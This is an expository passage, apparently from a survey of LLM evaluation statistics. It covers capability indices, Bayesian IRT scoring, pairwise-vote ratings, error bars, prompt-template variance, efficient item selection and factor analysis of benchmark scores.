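The program produces thousands of sets of values that are plausible given the data. A model's published score is its average over these sets, and the 90% credible interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have no interval because they define the scale. Uncertainty in their results widens the other models' intervals instead.

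Epoch puts scores on a common range and includes a model in the index only if at least four of its adjusted scores fall between 10% and 90%. Benchmarks on which the strongest models score within those limits may become difficult to find. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure.

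The new formula for noise cannot handle scores of exactly 0% or 100%, so Epoch changes them to 0.1% and 99.9%. Tim H (2026) points out in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the results depend on this choice. We can't tell from the data whether 99.9% is a better substitute than 99.5%.

Under the old method, Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 a score of 161.0 (interval 158.2 to 169.2) and GPT-5.5 Pro a score of 161.3 (interval 158.4 to 170.3). Overlapping intervals do not show how likely one model is to be better, partly because errors in the benchmark estimates can push both scores in the same direction. The Bayesian method can estimate that probability by counting how often one model comes out ahead across the plausible sets. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a 72% probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude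 Opus 5.5 and a 99% probability that it is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. These probabilities assume that the formula is right and that one ability is enough to describe each model.

Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 when Anthropic released it on 9 November 2026. The previous record was GPT-6 Astra's 169.

Epoch AI has also used the index to measure how long each model stayed in first place. GPT-4 led for roughly a year after its release in March 2023. The next longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The length of a lead depends on release dates as well as the pace of progress, since a company that releases a small improvement every two months will keep replacing its own model in first place.

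The index also has versions for single fields. In *Domain-specific ECI*, Epoch AI keeps the difficulties and slopes from the general index and re-estimates each model's ability using only its scores in one field, such as mathematics. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reported results from these versions when the model was new.

| Model | General | Mathematics | Software engineering |
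|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 170 | 164 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | – | 167 |

The separate versions for each field partly address the objection that one number is too few. But readers cannot use them to tell whether models have improved faster at mathematics than at software engineering, because Epoch scales all the versions to rise at the same overall pace.

### Measuring progress

A common scale lets researchers draw one trend line across several generations of benchmarks. Ho and colleagues found that the best models improved by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. That is about 13 to 16 points a year on Epoch's index, depending on which release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet is the anchor. From GPT-5 in August 2025 to Claude Fable 5.2, the highest score on the index rose by 24 points in 15 months, or about 19 points a year.

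Progress seems to have sped up in 2024. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score has grown 90% faster since April of that year, around the time reasoning models arrived. Growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% in October 2024. When Ho and colleagues tested their own method for detecting accelerations on simulated data with a steady trend, it wrongly detected one in 38% of cases on average. The finding therefore depends heavily on other evidence, such as METR's.

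The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, divides the trend by company and finds that OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, while Anthropic's rate of improvement did not change until late 2025, when it also roughly doubled. If so, the late-2025 change may have come from the same training method reaching another company rather than from AI tools speeding up AI research. The overall record is not enough to distinguish these explanations, because it follows whichever company is ahead.

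AI companies have begun to discuss such measures as a way to pace development. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's trend in pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before any later training. He proposed that companies set common limits based on loss and other measurements, and cross each one only when they understood and could monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* with Anthropic's own loss curve and a list of drawbacks. The main drawback is that loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to solve problems and write code.

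The table gives Kaplan's examples, as reported in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). Lower loss is better. Each company measures loss with its own code, so the values cannot be compared between companies.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Claude models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 |
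| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 was the best of the four OpenAI models at predicting text but scored 12 points below o3. A limit on loss alone would have missed most of the difference between GPT-4o and o3. Kaplan also warns that such a limit could push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may be riskier. He proposes combining several measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

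Anthropic's version of Epoch's index combines internal and external benchmarks, according to the explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. The two versions give similar scores where they can be compared. Epoch's August 2026 data put Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 141.8 and o3 at 147.1. Outsiders cannot check Anthropic's internal results, however. If a limit were set on an index score, a company could try to stay below it by skipping the benchmarks on which its model did best.

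### What a point is worth

Epoch AI describes its scale as linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that these equal steps come from the assumed logistic curve. That curve treats a rise from 50% to 60% as the same gain in ability as one from 90% to 93.1%, because both multiply the odds by 1.5. Other S-shaped curves fit benchmark scores about as well and would space the models differently.

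The essay acknowledges that the choice of curve makes little difference to the broad picture. It identifies a larger problem, which is that people design benchmarks to separate the models available at the time. If progress slowed while each new benchmark covered a narrower range of ability than the last, scores on the new benchmarks could still climb at the usual rate. The fit can show the slowdown only if every benchmark follows the same curve, apart from being shifted or stretched. If the curves can have different shapes, the scores reveal the order of the models but not the distances between them. The essay adds that METR's time horizon may have the same problem, which would make its agreement with the index about 2024 weaker support than it seems.

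Even if a scale measures benchmark ability evenly, equal gains on it need not be equally useful. When Epoch AI launched the index, five points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon. If that still held, the 24 points between GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5.2 would mean tasks about 28 times as long. Steady progress in index points would then be exponential progress in time horizon, and neither measures the hours of work that a model saves. Epoch agrees that quantities people care about may not be linear in index points.

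### Selective results and shifting scores

The formula handles missing scores well if they are missing for reasons unrelated to how the model did. But developers can choose which results to publish. If a model scores 50% on one new benchmark and 35% on another of equal difficulty, and its developer reports only the 50%, the fit will overestimate the model's ability.

Epoch AI accepts that this could bias the index. It adds results from its own tests and from independent leaderboards, which are published whether or not the model does well. This reduces the bias but does not correct for developers training models to do well on the benchmarks themselves. Epoch sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more aggressively, so the index may understate the lead of closed models.

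New results can also change old scores, because the program estimates everything together. If the formula fits exactly, ability estimates do not depend on which items were used, apart from sampling error. A glossary from the statistics software company Stata calls this property invariance. Large shifts after Epoch adds a benchmark would therefore suggest that the formula does not fit well.

The shifts so far seem modest. Bogaart and colleagues report that changing to the Bayesian method moved scores by about one point on average for models stronger than GPT-4. GPT-6 Astra rose from 166 at its launch to 169 in November, and new data and the new method may both have contributed. Some movement comes from the anchors, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, which Epoch keeps 20 points apart. If new results shrank the estimated gap between them by 5%, Epoch would have to stretch the scale, and a model at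 170 would rise to about 171 without any change in its own results.

### Votes between pairs of models

Some tests produce no percentage score at all. On Chatbot Arena, people see answers from two models and vote for the one they prefer. The Bradley–Terry model turns such votes into a scale by giving each model a strength, s. The chance that model i beats model j is

P(i beats j) = sᵢ / (sᵢ + sⱼ)

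A model with strength 3 beats a model with strength 1 in 75% of votes. Missing comparisons can be predicted the same way as missing scores. If U beats V with odds of 2 to 1, and V beats W with odds of 3 to 1, U should beat W with odds of 6 to 1, or 86% of the time.

If we write each strength as e^C, the formula becomes 1 / (1 + e^(−(Cᵢ − Cⱼ))). This is the IRT formula with a slope of 1 and a rival model in place of the benchmark. Elo ratings use the same curve, scaled so that a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1.

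Bradley–Terry strengths have a real zero, which IRT abilities lack. A model with strength 0 would lose every vote, and doubling a model's strength doubles its odds against every opponent. But strength measures only how often a model wins. As *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues, a model that wins 99.9% of coding contests is not therefore 1,000 times better at coding. The strengths also depend on who votes, what they ask and which models companies enter.

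The Bradley–Terry model gives each language model a single strength, so it cannot represent circular preferences. If voters prefer U to V, V to W and W to U, each 60% of the time and with equal numbers of votes, the best fit gives all three the same strength and predicts a 50% win rate for every pair.

Ho and colleagues point out that their approach is cheaper because it reuses published scores instead of collecting new votes, and that it also estimates how difficult each benchmark is. Benchmark scores and Elo ratings are hard to combine because the benchmark formula needs scores between 0 and 1, while Elo ratings have no upper limit. Epoch AI therefore leaves Elo-based tests such as WebDev Arena out of its index.

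## How many questions and prompts are enough

Every score and ranking described so far is computed from a limited number of answers, and a different sample of items or templates would have changed it somewhat. More items, templates and repeated runs make a score more stable, but they also multiply the number of answers the models must generate. An evaluator therefore needs to know how large the error in a score is, where it comes from, and whether adding items, templates or runs would reduce it most.

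### The standard error of a score

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items in a dataset as a random sample from a much larger pool of similar questions. The standard error of a score is how far it typically lies from the score the model would get on the whole pool. For an accuracy p on n independent items, it is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

If a model answers 80% of 400 items correctly, the standard error of its accuracy is √(0.16/400), or 2 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, from about 76% to 84%. Halving the interval's width requires 1,600 items, because the standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of items.

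Published error bars may show either a standard error or a confidence interval. *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* criticizes most of them for lacking a clear label. If a bar of ±2 points shows one standard error, the 95% confidence interval is about ±3.9 points.

The formula is also unreliable on small datasets. It relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent marks roughly follows a bell curve. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) argues against relying on the theorem with fewer than a few hundred items. If a model answers all 30 items of a test correctly, the formula gives a standard error of zero, even though a model with a true accuracy of 95% would get a perfect score about a fifth of the time. Intervals calculated from exact binomial probabilities avoid this problem.

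### Items that come in groups

Many datasets ask several questions about one passage, or translate one question into several languages. A model that misreads the passage may get all its questions wrong, so the marks are not independent. Miller corrects for this with a clustered standard error:

SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

Here s̄ is the average mark, and the sum covers every pair of different items i and j in the same group, counted in both orders. If a model tends to get the items in a group all right or all wrong, most of the products are positive and the error grows. Miller calculated both versions for Anthropic models on three datasets.

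| Dataset | Items | Groups | SE if items were independent | Clustered SE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (questions on passages) | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 |
| RACE-H (reading exams) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| MGSM (mathematics in ten languages) | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 |

On DROP, the correct standard error is three times the naive one, which treats questions as independent, so the benchmark's 9,622 questions give only about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones. *Enough is enough* makes the same point about estimates of latent ability, whose precision grows in proportion to the number of items only if nothing except ability links a model's results on different items.

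Testing an item with several templates groups its marks too. If an evaluator runs 100 items with ten templates each, the 1,000 marks fall into only 100 groups. Treating the marks as independent could make the error bar up to three times too narrow.

### Comparing two models on the same items

Suppose model A scores 80% and model B scores 77% on the same 400 items. If they had been tested on different items, the standard error of the difference would be √(SE_A² + SE_B²), or 2.9 points. With the same items, an analyst can compare the models item by item, which removes the variation that comes from drawing an easy or hard set.

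Say that only A is right on 40 items and only B is right on 28. On the other 332 the two models get the same mark. The standard error of the difference is then

√(40 + 28 − 12²/400) / 400 = 2.1 points

The 95% interval for A's lead runs from −1 to 7 points, compared with −2.7 to 8.7 without pairing. Pairing requires nothing extra, and it helps whenever two models tend to do poorly on the same items. Miller recommends publishing the paired error and the correlation between the models' marks, since readers cannot work these out from two separate scores.

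Even with pairing, 400 items cannot show that A is better. Miller's formula for the number of items needed is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / δ²

where V is the variance of the difference between the two models' marks on an item and δ is the smallest lead worth detecting. The two constants give a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real lead of that size. V is about 0.17 in the example, so detecting a lead of 3 points takes about 1,500 items, and a lead of 1 point takes more than 13,000. Miller's own example has a lower V and needs 969 items, which is why he suggests that new tests contain at least 1,000.

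A suite with many models also produces many comparisons. Ten equally good models form 45 pairs, and with a 5% false-alarm rate, about two would show a "significant" difference by chance.

### Asking the same question again

Since a model's answers to one prompt can vary, part of the error comes from the particular answers it happened to give. If an evaluator collects K answers to each item and averages them, the variance of the score is

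(V_items + V_runs / K) / n

V_items is the variance in the model's chance of success across items, and V_runs is the variance between repeated answers to the same item, averaged over items. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) shows that the variance of the difference between two models can be split the same way.

Repeats shrink only the second term. In Miller's example, a model's chances of success are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so V_items is 1/12 and V_runs is 1/6. Two answers per item cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds.

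Repeated runs often help less with real models. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) found that differences between tasks made up 59% to 95% of the variance on a programming benchmark, depending on the model. Unlimited repeats would remove only the rest of the variance, which would reduce the standard error by 3% to 23%.

Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to remove this noise, because that changes the model being tested and may not reduce the error at all. In a true-or-false version of his example, a model at temperature zero always gives its more likely answer. Every chance of success above one half becomes 1 and every chance below it becomes 0, so V_items rises from 1/12 to 1/4. This equals the total variance of a single answer at the normal temperature, but at temperature zero, repeating the question can't reduce it.

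When the first token is the answer, an evaluator can use the probability of the correct token as the score, which removes the noise between runs without repeating the question. However, this scores the probabilities instead of the written answer, and the two can give different results.

### Why more items cannot remove prompt variance

The choice of template adds another error. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter, explains how to combine such sources using generalizability theory, which splits the variance of a score among the conditions that could have been different. If every one of n items is run with every one of k templates, r times each, the error variance of a model's score is

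V(item)/n + V(template)/k + V(item × template)/(nk) + V(run)/(nkr)

V(template) measures how much a template raises or lowers the model's overall score, and V(item × template) measures how much the template helps on some items and hurts on others. V(template) is not divided by the number of items, n, so adding items leaves that term unchanged.

Suppose a model's true accuracy varies between templates with a standard deviation of 2 points. With one template and 400 items, the template and the items each contribute an error of 2 points, for a total of √(4 + 4), or 2.8 points. The total falls to 2.1 points with 4,000 items and 2.0 points with 40,000. With 40,000 items, the published error bar, calculated from the items alone, would be 0.2 points.

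Other shared conditions have the same effect. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) applies this reasoning to LLM judges that favour particular models. Only adding more judges can reduce the error from this bias.

Some of the template error cancels out in comparisons between models. If a template lowers every model's score by 3 points, the ranking stays the same. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using language models to rate learners' writing, separates errors that change the ranking from errors that shift all the scores together. The earlier experiments found that templates often cause both kinds of error.

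### How many prompts ReliableEval asks for

Lior, Habba and colleagues (2025), in *ReliableEval*, propose a way to find the number of templates a dataset needs. They define an evaluation as reliable if its results are unlikely to differ by more than a chosen margin from the results over all prompts with the same meaning. They suggest a margin of 0.01, or one percentage point of accuracy, and a probability of at least 90%. The method has four steps:

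1. Choose the margin and the probability.
2. List the features of the prompt that may change without changing the task, such as the instruction, the option labels and the solved examples.
3. Run one reference model many times, 100 in their experiment, drawing a new combination of features each time. Then find the smallest number of draws whose mean and variance almost always fall within the margin of the results for all 100.
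4. Run every model with that many draws, and report the median and spread of the scores.

The number of draws needed depends mainly on how much scores vary between draws. If the standard deviation is 1 point, about four draws keep the mean within a point of its true value 95% of the time. A standard deviation of 2 points requires 16 draws, and 3 points requires 35. These figures use 95% because the third step compares the margin with the 95th percentile of the errors, which is slightly stricter than the stated 90%.

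Treating the 100 draws as if they were all possible prompts underestimates the number of draws needed when scores vary a lot. With a standard deviation of 3 points, the method gives about 26 draws instead of 35. The margin of 0.01 is also far too loose for the variance. A standard deviation of 3 points is a variance of only 0.0009, so an estimate could be ten times too high and still fall within the margin. The method therefore makes the average score reliable but guarantees little about the spread.

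Lior and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on MMLU, GPQA Diamond and SimpleQA. For the two multiple-choice tests, they varied prompts as DOVE did. The models' score ranges often overlapped, so a developer could have picked a prompt that put its own model first. The number of draws needed differed by dataset and model. Llama 3.1 8B needed at least as many as Llama 3.3 70B. This suggests that evaluators can use a small model to plan the tests of a larger one, although two models from one family are weak evidence.

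On SimpleQA, each draw also used a new sample of 1,000 questions. That alone could move a score by more than a point, so not all the variation there came from the prompts.

*The LALA Benchmark* (2026), a test of literary and linguistic analysis, used up to ten wordings for each of its 222 questions. Even this small dataset therefore required 2,131 prompts per model and 36,227 answers in all, each scored by two LLM judges. The extra wordings make the result for these questions steadier, but the 2,131 prompts still cover only 222 separate questions.

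### Choosing a smaller set of items

Since templates and repeats multiply the number of model runs, researchers have looked for ways to use fewer items. Many items are redundant because models that succeed on one tend to succeed on others like it.

*Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)* (Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues, 2024) introduced Flash-HELM, which tests models near the top of a ranking on more examples. It first runs a new model on a small random sample from each dataset to place it roughly. Testing stops there if the model ranks low, but a model near the top gets a larger sample because the gaps there are small and people care more about the order. On HELM this often cut computation by a factor of 100 or more with little change to the ranking. The method reduces computation by scoring weak models less precisely, so it suits a leaderboard better than a study of small models.

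tinyBenchmarks (Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues, 2024) chooses particular items instead of sampling at random:

1. Collect the marks of many earlier models on every item.
2. Fit an item response model to estimate each item's difficulty and slope.
3. Group items with similar values, and choose the one nearest the centre of each group. This item is called an anchor, and its weight is the share of all items in its group.
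4. Run the new model on the anchors only, and estimate its ability from the results.
5. Predict its marks on the other items, and combine this prediction with the weighted average over the anchors.

With 100 anchors in place of about 14,000 MMLU questions, the estimated score was within about 2 points of the full score on average.

In *metabench* (2025), Kipnis, Voudouris and colleagues reduced six benchmarks, including MMLU, GSM8K and HellaSwag, to under 3% of their 28,632 items. Using results from more than 5,000 language models, they dropped items that did little to separate the models, fitted item response models to the rest, and kept the items that gave the most information across the range of abilities. A regression then converted the estimated abilities back into ordinary scores, with a typical error of 1.24 points for a single benchmark and 0.58 points for the average of all six.

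Adaptive testing chooses different items for each model. It starts with an item of medium difficulty and updates its estimate of the model's ability after each answer. It then picks the item expected to be most informative at that ability, and stops when the estimate is precise enough or the budget runs out. An item's information is α²P(1 − P), where α is its slope and P is the model's chance of answering correctly. For a given slope, information is highest when P is 50% and falls to about a fifth of that when P is 95%. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) used this method to test language models during training. On MMLU, the method gave less noisy results than random sampling while using a fiftieth as many items.

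No selection method can help if the dataset lacks items that are hard enough. The Stanford AIMS Lab warns that a saturated benchmark can still have high overall reliability. Adaptive tests also give different models different items, so analysts lose most of the advantage of a paired comparison.

### PromptEval

The same idea can reduce the number of answers needed to test many templates. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues) introduced PromptEval, which estimates a model's score under every template in a set from a small share of the possible answers. An MMLU subject has about 250 items on average, so testing one model on a subject takes about 25,000 answers with 100 templates and 500 with two. Spreading 500 answers over all 100 templates gives each template only five items, which is far too few for a useful average because a template could score badly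 just by getting five hard items.

PromptEval corrects for this by estimating each item's difficulty and each template's effect together. It uses the item response formula with every slope set to 1 and the template's effect in place of the model's ability. The evaluator assigns items to templates so that answers are spread about evenly across both. A logistic regression then estimates the difficulties and effects in a few seconds on a laptop. Each template's score is a weighted average of its observed marks and the predicted marks for the items it did not get. Sorting the 100 estimated scores gives the median, the worst few and the best few.

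The regression can also use features of the templates, such as their punctuation or a numerical summary of their meaning, so that results for one template inform the estimates for similar ones. Maia Polo and colleagues tested the method on 15 open models with 100 MMLU templates, and on the BIG-Bench Hard and LMENTRY results from the large paraphrase study. It accurately estimated the distribution of scores over the MMLU templates from only as many answers as two single-template runs would produce. Estimating the median took the fewest answers, and 200 per subject were usually enough. The 5th and 95th percentiles, which represent the scores an unlucky user and a skilled prompt writer might get, required more.

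Another experiment scored four models with an LLM judge, using 100 different prompts to instruct the judge. The scores estimated from 1,600 of a possible 80,500 judgements were off by 1.2 to 1.4 points on average, while plain averages of the same judgements were off by 6.5 to 7.7 points. The four models were close in ability, and their order changed under 36% of the judge prompts.

The formula has one number per template, so it assumes that a good template makes every question easier. It cannot represent a template that helps with some questions and hurts with others, which was common in earlier experiments. The results also describe only the templates in the set. If the set is narrow, PromptEval's estimate of the spread will be accurate for those templates but too small for prompts in general.

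In the MMLU data, the number of templates needed also depends on whether the score is for one subject or the whole benchmark. Within a single subject, most models' accuracy differed by around 10 points between their best and worst templates. Averaged over all 57 subjects, the difference was fairly small, and Llama 3 70B Instruct ranked first with every template.

### Models unlike the earlier ones

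tinyBenchmarks and similar methods learn from earlier models which items predict the rest. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, tested what happens when a new model is different. They compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, with full results for at least 84 models on each. In one test they split the models at random, using three quarters to fit the methods and the rest as "new" models. In the other they fitted the methods to the weakest half and predicted the scores of the top 30%. The table gives the average error in percentage points when each new model took only 50 or 200 items.

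| Method | Similar models, 50 items | Similar models, 200 items | Stronger models, 50 items | Stronger models, 200 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average of a random sample | 4.8 | 2.1 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Random sample with regression | 2.9 | 1.5 | 13.6 | 11.1 |
| tinyBenchmarks' combined method | 3.3 | 1.4 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
| Random sample with corrected predictions | 3.3 | 1.8 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

When the tested models were similar to those used to fit it, a regression on a random sample of 50 items did slightly better than tinyBenchmarks' chosen anchors. Learning how the sample relates to the full score therefore seems to matter more than choosing the items. When the tested models were stronger, the regression's error rose to 13.6 points, almost three times that of a plain average. Adding items barely helped, because the error came from applying a pattern learned on weaker models.

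The criticism applies less to tinyBenchmarks. On stronger models, its combined method was about as accurate as a plain average with 50 items and somewhat worse with 200. But it no longer saved money, which evaluators most want to do on new frontier models because they are expensive to run. The test is harsher than the conditions at most real releases, since it leaves out the models between the weakest half and the top 30%, and an evaluator would normally have results from a new model's closest rivals.

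Zhang and colleagues also conclude that a plain average over twice as many items beats every other method. Their figures support this for stronger models but not for similar models, where the regression with 50 items had an average error of 2.9 points, against 3.3 for a plain average over 100.

*Beyond One-Size-Fits-All* also found that new models often do not succeed and fail on the same items as earlier ones, and proposes choosing a separate subset for each model. Another response is to keep the predictions but correct them using the new model's own answers, as the last method in the table does. Fisch, Deutsch and colleagues (2026), in *CollabEval*, developed this approach further. Their method works on a table with a row for each model and a column for each item:

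1. Fill in the rows of earlier models, and run the new model on a random sample of items.
2. Predict the gaps in its row by matrix completion, which looks for a few patterns that explain most of the table.
3. Hide some of the new model's known marks, predict them from the rest, and measure the average error.
4. Correct the predicted score by that error.

Suppose the predictions average 70% over 1,000 items. On the 200 items that the new model was tested on, they average 72%, but its real score is 68%. The predictions are 4 points too high on those items, so the estimate for the whole dataset is 66%. If the predictions are useless, the method gives them little weight, and the estimate is close to the model's average score on the sample.

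On five benchmarks, including MMLU and SWE-bench, CollabEval's 90% confidence intervals contained the score on the full benchmark about 90% of the time. When the new model took only a small share of the items, the intervals were over 20% narrower on average than those from a plain random sample, which would need roughly 56% more items to match them. For differences between two new models, the intervals were over 30% narrower on average, but part of this improvement comes from giving both models the same items, while the baseline gave them different ones.

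Correcting the predictions partly answers the criticism. It protects against a large bias, even for an unusual model, but it cannot preserve the savings. In the test with stronger models, corrected predictions reduced the average error by only about 13% with 50 items and 2% with 200. Fisch and colleagues also found the smallest gains when all the earlier models were weak, and they suggest updating the set of earlier models regularly.

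Item response methods normally need answers from many models to estimate how hard an item is. Amortised evaluation instead predicts difficulty from the item's text, so evaluators can add new items without first running dozens of models on them. In *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) trained a model to make these predictions and a generator to write questions of a chosen difficulty. The ability estimates still depend on the same items being hard for a new model as for earlier ones.

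*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) predicts scores on whole benchmarks without running them, and estimates how far to trust each prediction. Disagreement among several prediction methods is one sign that a prediction may be wrong. Such disagreement would help identify unusual models, but methods trained on the same earlier results can all make the same mistake.

### Dividing a fixed budget

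Suppose an evaluator can afford 4,000 answers from each model on one dataset, and wants the model's average accuracy over items and templates. A pilot run suggests these variances, with marks of 0 or 1:

- 0.10 between items
- 0.0004 between templates, which is a standard deviation of 2 points
- 0.03 for the interaction of items and templates
- 0.03 between repeated runs

The table gives the standard error for five ways to spend the budget.

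| Plan | Items | Templates | Runs of each prompt | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat every prompt | 400 | 1 | 10 | 2.7 points |
| Use as many items as possible | 4,000 | 1 | 1 | 2.1 points |
| Run every item with every template | 400 | 10 | 1 | 1.7 points |
| Give each item one of ten templates | 4,000 | 10 | 1 | 0.9 points |
| Give each item one of 100 templates | 4,000 | 100 | 1 | 0.7 points |

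For the third plan, the error variance is 0.10/400 + 0.0004/10 + 0.03/4,000 + 0.03/4,000, or 0.000305, and its square root is 1.7 points. The last two plans do better because each of their 4,000 answers uses a different item, so they sample both items and templates widely. Repeated runs help least because they reduce only the variance between runs. When one answer takes an agent hours of work, the budget covers far fewer answers and new items matter more. With only 400 answers, 40 items with ten templates each give an error of 5.2 points, compared with 2.8 points for 400 items with one template. Giving each of the 400 items one of ten templates lowers the error to 2.1 points.

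Many datasets have fewer than 4,000 items. If this one had only 400, the items alone would contribute an error of 1.6 points, and adding templates or repeats could not reduce the total error below that. Running every item with ten templates would already bring the error close to this limit. If the evaluator cares only about these 400 items and not about similar ones, the item variance no longer counts, and templates become the main source of error.

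*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* tested such a plan on 200 items with four prompt variants. Items accounted for about 80% of the variance, so after a pilot on 30 items, the plan added the other 170 before adding prompts. A plan that used only one prompt stopped improving once it had used all 200 items, and at larger budgets the guided plan had half the error of the one-prompt plan.

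The pilot needs some repeated runs to separate the interaction of items and templates from the variation between runs. The method in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) lets evaluators repeat only some tasks, and it can give a narrower confidence interval at the same cost when the repeated runs agree.

To compare models, the evaluator should assign a template to each item once and use the same assignment for every model, so that effects the models share cancel. This design is not enough for a developer who wants to find the best or worst template, because 40 answers per template are too few to rank 100 templates directly. PromptEval's regression can use the same answers to estimate the spread of scores across templates, but the evaluator would still have to retest the template that appears best on new items.

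If the 4,000 answers are divided among ten datasets instead of coming from one, each dataset gets 400. With ten templates per dataset, divided among its items, and the same variances as before, the standard error is 2.1 points for each dataset but 0.7 for the average of all ten. So 4,000 answers can be enough to tell two models apart by their overall average but far too few to tell which is better at law.

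## What patterns across many tasks reveal about models

The pattern of scores across models can help show whether datasets measure different abilities or the same one, which an overall average cannot show. If the same models do well in law and physics, the two tests may depend on something in common. Researchers have used such patterns to look for a general ability in language models and to check whether safety benchmarks measure anything other than capability.

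### Components and factors

The table shows invented scores for four models on four tests. The last two columns come from principal component analysis (PCA), which summarises many columns of numbers in a few.

| Model | Reading | Law | Maths | Coding | First component | Second component |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 76 | 62 | 72 | 48 | 2.35 | 0.39 |
| F | 56 | 50 | 68 | 52 | 0.78 | −1.18 |
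| G | 60 | 54 | 48 | 32 | −0.78 | 1.18 |
| H | 48 | 34 | 52 | 28 | −2.35 | −0.39 |

Reading and law correlate at 0.92, and so do maths and coding. Tests from different pairs correlate less, at 0.54 or 0.62. PCA first rescales the tests to have the same mean and spread. It then finds the weighted sum of tests on which the models differ most, where the squared weights add up to 1. Here each test gets a weight of 0.5, so the first component measures overall performance. It accounts for 77% of the variance.

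The second component is the weighted sum that captures the most remaining variance while being uncorrelated with the first. It accounts for 19% of the variance, and its weights are 0.5 for reading and law and −0.5 for maths and coding. Model F is better at maths and coding than its overall level suggests, and model G is better at reading and law. Because every weight in the first component is positive, every later component must have both positive and negative weights, so the minus signs do not mean that skill in reading harms skill in maths.

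A large first component is another way of describing positive correlations. If p tests have an average correlation of r, the first component accounts for at least

(1 + (p − 1)r) / p

of the variance. In the example r is 0.69, which gives 77%.

Factor analysis starts from an explicit model of where the scores come from:

x = Lf + e

Here x is a model's list of scores, and f is its position on a few unobserved factors. L holds the loadings, or how strongly each factor affects each test, and e is the part of each score specific to that test, including noise. PCA has no error term, so some of the noise ends up in the components.

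The same data can support different lists of factors. An analyst could replace the two components above with the average of reading and law and the average of maths and coding. These two averages correlate at 0.60 and contain the same information as the components. One report might therefore describe a general ability with a small contrast, and another might describe two related abilities, even though the scores are identical.

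### Evidence for a general factor

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), Burnell, Hao and colleagues analysed HELM results for 29 models on 27 tasks. They found three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension (33% of the variance), language modelling (31%) and reasoning (17%). They concluded that language model capabilities are not monolithic.

Burnell and colleagues' data also contain a large general component. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56, so the first principal component must account for at least 58% of the variance. The comprehension factor correlated at 0.51 with reasoning and 0.43 with language modelling. The three-factor model also fitted poorly. Its comparative fit index was 0.70, and researchers usually want at least 0.90. Burnell and colleagues expected a poor fit with so few models.

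The language modelling factor may partly reflect how its tasks are scored. Three of its four main tasks measure how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, while most of the other tasks are scored on the model's answers. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, had a correlation of −0.50 with this factor and 0.44 with reasoning. This would make sense if tuning improves a model's answers but makes it worse at continuing ordinary text.

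Ilić and Gignac (2023) studied more models in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* and found a stronger general factor. They took 3,862 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, removed near-duplicates by comparing scores and names, and kept 591. The average correlation among 12 tests was 0.73, compared with about 0.45 to 0.50 among tests of human cognitive ability. The general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance, and a second factor covered knowledge and reading.

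Ilić and Gignac expected to find four narrower factors, based on a theory of human intelligence, but that model did not give an interpretable solution. Their correlations show that such categories can fit badly. Scores on US history and health knowledge correlated at 0.95, while scores on two sets of elementary mathematics questions correlated at only 0.35. The mathematics sets had only 51 and 41 questions, which made their scores less reliable, but correcting for this raises the correlation only to about 0.44.

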